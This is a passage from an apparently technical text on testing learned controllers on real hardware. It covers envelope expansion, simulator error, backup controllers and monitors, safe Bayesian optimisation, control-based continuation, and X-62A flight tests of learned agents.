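A report should record the exact starting state, disturbance and software version for each failure so that others can replay it. It should also state the search budget, because finding no failure in 50 searches is much weaker evidence than finding none in 50,000. Regulators ask for coverage metrics and targets, and any percentage given should state what it is a percentage of, because 73 per cent coverage of a box that experts would have liked does not mean the same coverage of the declared envelope.

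## Moving the tests from simulation to hardware

Unlike a fall in simulation, which wastes only a few seconds of computing, a fall on hardware can end the test campaign. Testers therefore approach a physical limit in steps small enough that they can predict each result from the earlier ones. They also protect the machine in ways that affect what the tests can reveal.

### Envelope expansion

Flight testers call this stepwise approach envelope expansion. They start well inside the expected limits and repeat four actions:

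1. Predict what the instruments will record at the next test point, and decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable.
2. Fly the point.
3. Compare the recording with the prediction.
4. Proceed if they agree. Otherwise stop, find the reason and correct the model before going any closer to the limit.

The comparison gives an earlier warning than a record of passes and failures. Suppose the pendulum's weak motor delivers only 90 per cent of its rated torque, and nobody knows this. The controller brakes at full torque until the rod stops.

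| Push from upright (rad/s) | Predicted peak tilt (rad) | Measured peak tilt (rad) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.109 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 0.147 | 0.176 | 20% |
| 1.3 | 0.182 | 0.229 | 26% |
| 1.45 | 0.258 | Falls | |

The controller recovers from the first four pushes, but the rod tilts further than predicted from the start, and the excess keeps growing. The tester can calculate from the second push alone that the motor delivers about 1.8 newton-metres instead of 2. With that value, the model's largest catchable push drops from 1.56 to 1.40 radians per second, so the tester can cancel the last test, at 1.45. A log of only passes and failures would give no reason to cancel it.

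Some limits can be reached with less warning. In flutter, the airflow over a wing feeds an oscillation in which the wing bends and twists. Flight testers usually measure how quickly small vibrations die away at each speed, and stop before the damping reaches zero. *Reduced-order modelling of flutter oscillations using normal forms and scientific machine learning* (Lee, Barton and Renson, 2020) studies a model wing section for which this is not enough. Small vibrations die away up to a little over 18 metres per second, but a large self-sustaining oscillation is already possible at 15. Between those speeds there is also a smaller, unstable oscillation, and a gust that pushes the wing beyond it starts the large one. The tester therefore has to vary the size of the disturbance at each speed.

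If the controller is retrained between flights, earlier measurements of the plant, such as the motor's torque, remain valid, but measurements of the closed loop apply only to the old network. A trend that mixes results from two networks may not predict the behavior of either, so it helps to keep the network unchanged for a whole series of test points.

After retraining, the tester can feed the recorded sensor readings to the new network and look for commands that differ from the old ones. This needs no flight time, but it covers only states that the old controller reached. The build-up then starts again from a mild point, and its steps can be larger than before as long as the measurements match a simulation of the new network.

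### Model error near physical limits

A simulator that is accurate in ordinary operation can still put the limit too high or too low. Suppose the pendulum's motor responds 0.05 seconds late. After a push, the rod moves unopposed for that long, which lowers the largest push that any controller can catch from 1.56 to 1.29 radians per second. In a simulator without the delay, the controller would recover from a push of 1.4 that topples the real rod. Delay also affects small motions, and with $k=10$ and $d=2$ the upright position becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.15 seconds.

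Friction has the opposite effect, because it helps the motor brake. Dry friction of 0.2 newton-metres in the pivot raises the limit to about 1.72 radians per second. A simulator without friction would then wrongly predict failure at 1.65. A simulator that leaves out both delay and friction may still give a roughly correct limit, because the two errors partly cancel.

The peak of a car's tyre force curve shifts with temperature and wear, and a few hard laps change both. If the simulated force falls too little beyond the peak, a sliding car recovers too easily and the tests miss failures that would occur on the real car. If the force falls too much, the simulated car fails where the real one would not.

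Simple aircraft models calculate lift from the current angle of attack alone. On a real wing, airflow that has separated often reattaches only at a smaller angle than the one at which it separated. The real aircraft can therefore stay stalled after the simulated one has recovered.

Many simulators used for walking robots treat the floor as rigid or as a very stiff spring, whereas a real foot can slip, sink or bounce. A network may learn to rely on grip that the real floor does not provide. Simulated contact can also produce brief spikes in force that trip the robot but would not occur on a real floor.

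### Checking a simulated failure on hardware

A search in simulation may find a failure caused by a gust or push that nobody can produce on demand. Shi and colleagues left the pushes out of their trial on the real four-legged robot because they could not produce them on demand. To test such a failure on hardware, the tester needs a substitute for the gust or push.

If the disturbance is brief, the tester can reproduce the state it produces. A sudden push to the pendulum changes only the rod's speed, so swinging the rod through upright at the resulting speed tests the same recovery. If the controller or its state estimator has memory, the tester also has to reproduce the sensor readings that lead up to that moment.

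The machine's own actuators can sometimes imitate a longer disturbance. An outside torque of 0.5 newton-metres that pushes the rod outwards has the same effect as removing 0.5 newton-metres from the motor's braking torque, so when the controller commands 2 newton-metres, the test software makes the motor deliver 1.5. A car's engine cannot imitate a sideways gust, because it cannot push the car sideways.

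If the full-strength test can't be run on the hardware, the tester can apply a weaker disturbance, record its actual force and timing, and replay the recording in the simulator. If the simulated and measured motions agree at several strengths, the failure predicted at full strength becomes more credible, though it remains a prediction.

Repeated runs close to the limit can end differently even when the simulator is good, because tiny differences determine whether a run ends in recovery or failure. A single fall or recovery is therefore weak evidence about the simulator. The tester should repeat each run, report how many failed, and compare the simulated and measured motions up to the point where they separate.

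### Backup controllers and where to switch

Many hardware tests use a monitor that checks the plant's state at every time step and switches to a backup controller if the state reaches a boundary. The backup is usually a simple control law that engineers have already tested thoroughly. The switching boundary has to lie well inside the region from which the backup can recover, because the switch takes time and the learned controller may do the wrong thing in the meantime.

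A backup that brakes the pendulum at full torque and then holds the rod upright can catch a rod that passes upright at up to 1.56 radians per second. If the monitor takes 0.05 seconds to detect the crossing and switch, and the learned controller pushes the rod outwards at full torque during that time, the same energy calculation as before gives a highest safe switching speed at upright of only 1.01 radians per second. If the monitor takes 0.01 seconds, the highest safe speed is 1.44 radians per second.

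Most plants have no such formula, but the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state, much as a predictive safety filter checks for a backup plan. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) discusses this kind of check. It also describes simulations in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with a safety filter in place.

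On an aircraft, the backup may be a human, who needs more time to respond than a program does. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. The plan confines the experiment to a smaller envelope within the aircraft's full envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. A human flies the aircraft into and out of the test range, and the team simulates every scenario before flying it.

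These margins can prevent a test from reaching the controller's limit. The one-neuron pendulum controller with $k=10$ and $d=2$ recovers from pushes of up to 1.46 radians per second. With the slower monitor, the backup takes over after every push above 1.01. The rod might end upright after every push between 1.1 and 1.4, but the tests would not measure whether the learned controller can recover from those pushes. The log should record any push that triggers a switch as untested rather than as a pass.

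The tester can recover part of the missing range by using a faster monitor or by justifying a limit on how wrong the learned controller's commands can be during the switch. The tester can also make failure less damaging, with a tether for a robot, a wide run-off area for a car or extra altitude for an aircraft. If a fall does no damage, the monitor can switch later or not at all.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

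Bayesian optimisation, which testers also use to search for failures in simulation, can automate a cautious build-up of tests on hardware. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses it to tune controllers on a real drone while avoiding settings that might be unsafe. Each choice of settings has a performance score and several safety scores, which must not be negative. The tester has to supply a set of settings known to be safe.

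After each flight, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untried setting a predicted score $\mu_i(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i(a)$. It treats a setting as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of every safety score is acceptable:

$$S=S_0\cup\big\{a:\ \mu_i(a)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_i(a)\ge0\ \text{ for every } i\big\}.$$

For each flight, the algorithm chooses the setting with the most uncertain score from those in $S$ that might perform best or whose results might enlarge $S$. Early flights mostly explore the boundary of $S$, and later ones alternate between exploring and improving performance.

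Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. The proof assumes that the scores vary smoothly in the way the statistical model specifies and that the measurement noise is limited. The algorithm cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings, so it never finds a better setting on the far side. For the drone, they fixed $\sqrt\beta$ at 2, which roughly limits the probability of an unsafe choice in each flight rather than over the whole campaign.

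The drone was a commercial quadrotor, and overhead cameras measured its position. In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned two gains for a one-metre move and counted a setting as safe if it did not perform much worse than the starting one. None of the 30 flights used an unsafe setting.

The second experiment used a different control law with adjustable response time and damping. When performance was the only constraint, the algorithm moved towards ever faster responses. These amplified the sensor noise, and the experiment ended with a serious crash. When Berkenkamp and colleagues also limited the drone's rotation rate to 0.5 radians per second, the algorithm stopped before violating the constraints. Good tracking had been a poor measure of safety, and the guarantee covers only the safety scores that the tester specifies.

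They then had the drone fly a circle of one metre radius and treated its speed as an outside condition. At each step, they chose the highest speed for which the model already predicted a safe setting. This raised the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second. At higher speeds, the drone would have strayed too far from the circle. The best settings became less aggressive as the speed rose, so the settings that gave the fastest response at low speed would have been unsafe at high speed.

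Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the method mostly suits problems with few settings, which rules out tuning all the weights of a network. A tester can instead keep the network fixed and use the method to choose pushes or speeds. The safety score then has to change evenly up to the limit. The difference between the push and the largest push the controller is estimated to catch changes this way, but the pendulum's peak tilt does not. A model fitted to peak tilts from gentle pushes could therefore wrongly predict that a push is safe when it would topple the rod.

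### Control-based continuation on a physical rig

Safe Bayesian optimisation avoids unstable motions, although these often mark the edge the tester wants to find. Control-based continuation adds feedback so that the tester can measure them on the machine itself.

*Experimental continuation of periodic orbits through a fold* (Sieber, Gonzalez-Buelga and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on a pendulum about 0.28 metres long. An actuator shook the pivot up and down, and the pendulum went over the top once per shake. If the shaking is strong enough, two such rotations exist, one stable and one unstable. When the pendulum is upside down, the pivot is up in the stable rotation and down in the unstable one. As the shaking weakens, the two rotations merge at a fold and disappear.

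The added feedback adjusts the pivot's motion to pull the rotation towards a target phase $\tilde\theta_0$, its average lead or lag relative to the shaking. With a shaking amplitude of $p$, the pendulum settles after two or three seconds at a measured phase $\Theta(p,\tilde\theta_0)$. The algorithm then adjusts $p$ and $\tilde\theta_0$ until

$$\Theta(p,\tilde\theta_0)-\tilde\theta_0=0 .$$

Once the feedback has nothing left to correct, the pendulum could perform the same rotation without it. An arclength condition, as in ordinary continuation, lets the procedure continue around the fold.

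Sieber and colleagues traced a branch at each of four shaking frequencies, from 2 to 5 hertz. Each trace took about 20 minutes, without anyone stopping or adjusting the experiment. Near the fold at 3 hertz, changing the shaking amplitude from 4.5 to 5.5 millimetres shifted the phase by about 60 degrees. That one-millimetre range was a few times the accuracy of the equipment, so finding these rotations by careful manual adjustment would have been extremely difficult. The traces ended where the rule for updating the target became unstable.

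The method has since become faster. *Experimental continuation in nonlinear dynamics* (Raze, Abeloos and Kerschen, 2024) traced a resonance of a thin clamped plate, including its unstable part, in 190 seconds. Lee and colleagues adapted the method to flutter, where no outside shaking sets the frequency, by making the feedback depend on the current phase of the oscillation. In a simulated test, this produced a diagram indistinguishable from the one they computed directly from the equations. They aim to use the method in a wind tunnel.

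Raze and colleagues also list unsolved problems. Experimenters still choose most feedback gains by trial and error and have no systematic way to find isolated branches. The methods cannot yet handle chaotic motion, and nearly all the experiments have involved small systems. Because the feedback makes every measured state stable, experimenters also have to check separately whether each state would be stable without it, for example by briefly switching the feedback off.

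To test a learned controller this way, the tester would leave it running and add the extra feedback. This is harder near an actuator's limit. At the one-neuron controller's unstable equilibrium, a tilt of 0.395 radians, the motor already uses 1.92 of the 2 newton-metres it can produce. The remaining 0.08 newton-metres cannot hold the rod if it drifts even 0.02 radians further out, so the experiment would need a second motor.

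### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses it to test flight control systems. In late 2022, after an upgrade to its computers, learned agents began to fly it in the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Space Daily reports that different agents from four developers flew the aircraft with a safety pilot on board. The programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, and its manager said this saved a year or more.

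The X-62A's main protection is a system of "safety trips" that predates the agents and was first proven in the late 1990s, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still seem to get worse at first and then slowly improve. The limits therefore need enough margin to allow for this delay.

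The team kept the safety trips unchanged while it changed the agents often. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could switch algorithms on board in minutes. In the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, far too many for one flight's results to show that the software on the next was safe. The unchanged safety trips made this pace possible because the evidence for them remained valid when the agents changed.

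The flights led up to the first dogfights between a learned agent and a human pilot in a real aircraft, in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights.

The simulator did not match real flight exactly. Shield AI, the agent's developer, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots on early flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this rule to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately on later flights.

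These flights are good evidence that a team can safely test learned agents that are still changing on a full-size fighter, but much weaker evidence about how the agents behave at the aircraft's limits. Gray told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The safety trips were meant to disconnect an agent before it reached a limit. Kohler counts the pilots' interventions but not the automatic trips, so his account does not show how often an agent came close to one.

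In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft while an agent controlled it. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the aircraft pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

That September, engineers used the X-62A to test a safety filter at the limits it was meant to enforce. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the filter, which blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. Human pilots deliberately pushed the aircraft against the limits, and the filter passed all 14 test points. Such flying tests the filter much harder than ordinary flying would, but a learned agent might approach a limit in ways that a pilot would not think to try.

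The school flew two further campaigns in April 2026. In one, an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Earlier tests had used simulated target data, so these flights added real sensor errors. Even 27 independent intercepts without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent, and intercepts on the same flight are not fully independent. According to the Air Force Test Center, the other campaign included tests of improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

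In July, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet, one of several converted for such tests. A new interface connects the agent to the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The X-62A's long record with its safety trips does not automatically apply to this interface, which needs its own tests of how quickly and reliably a pilot can take over. DARPA plans to test several agents on these jets and to move on to combat beyond visual range with multiple aircraft.
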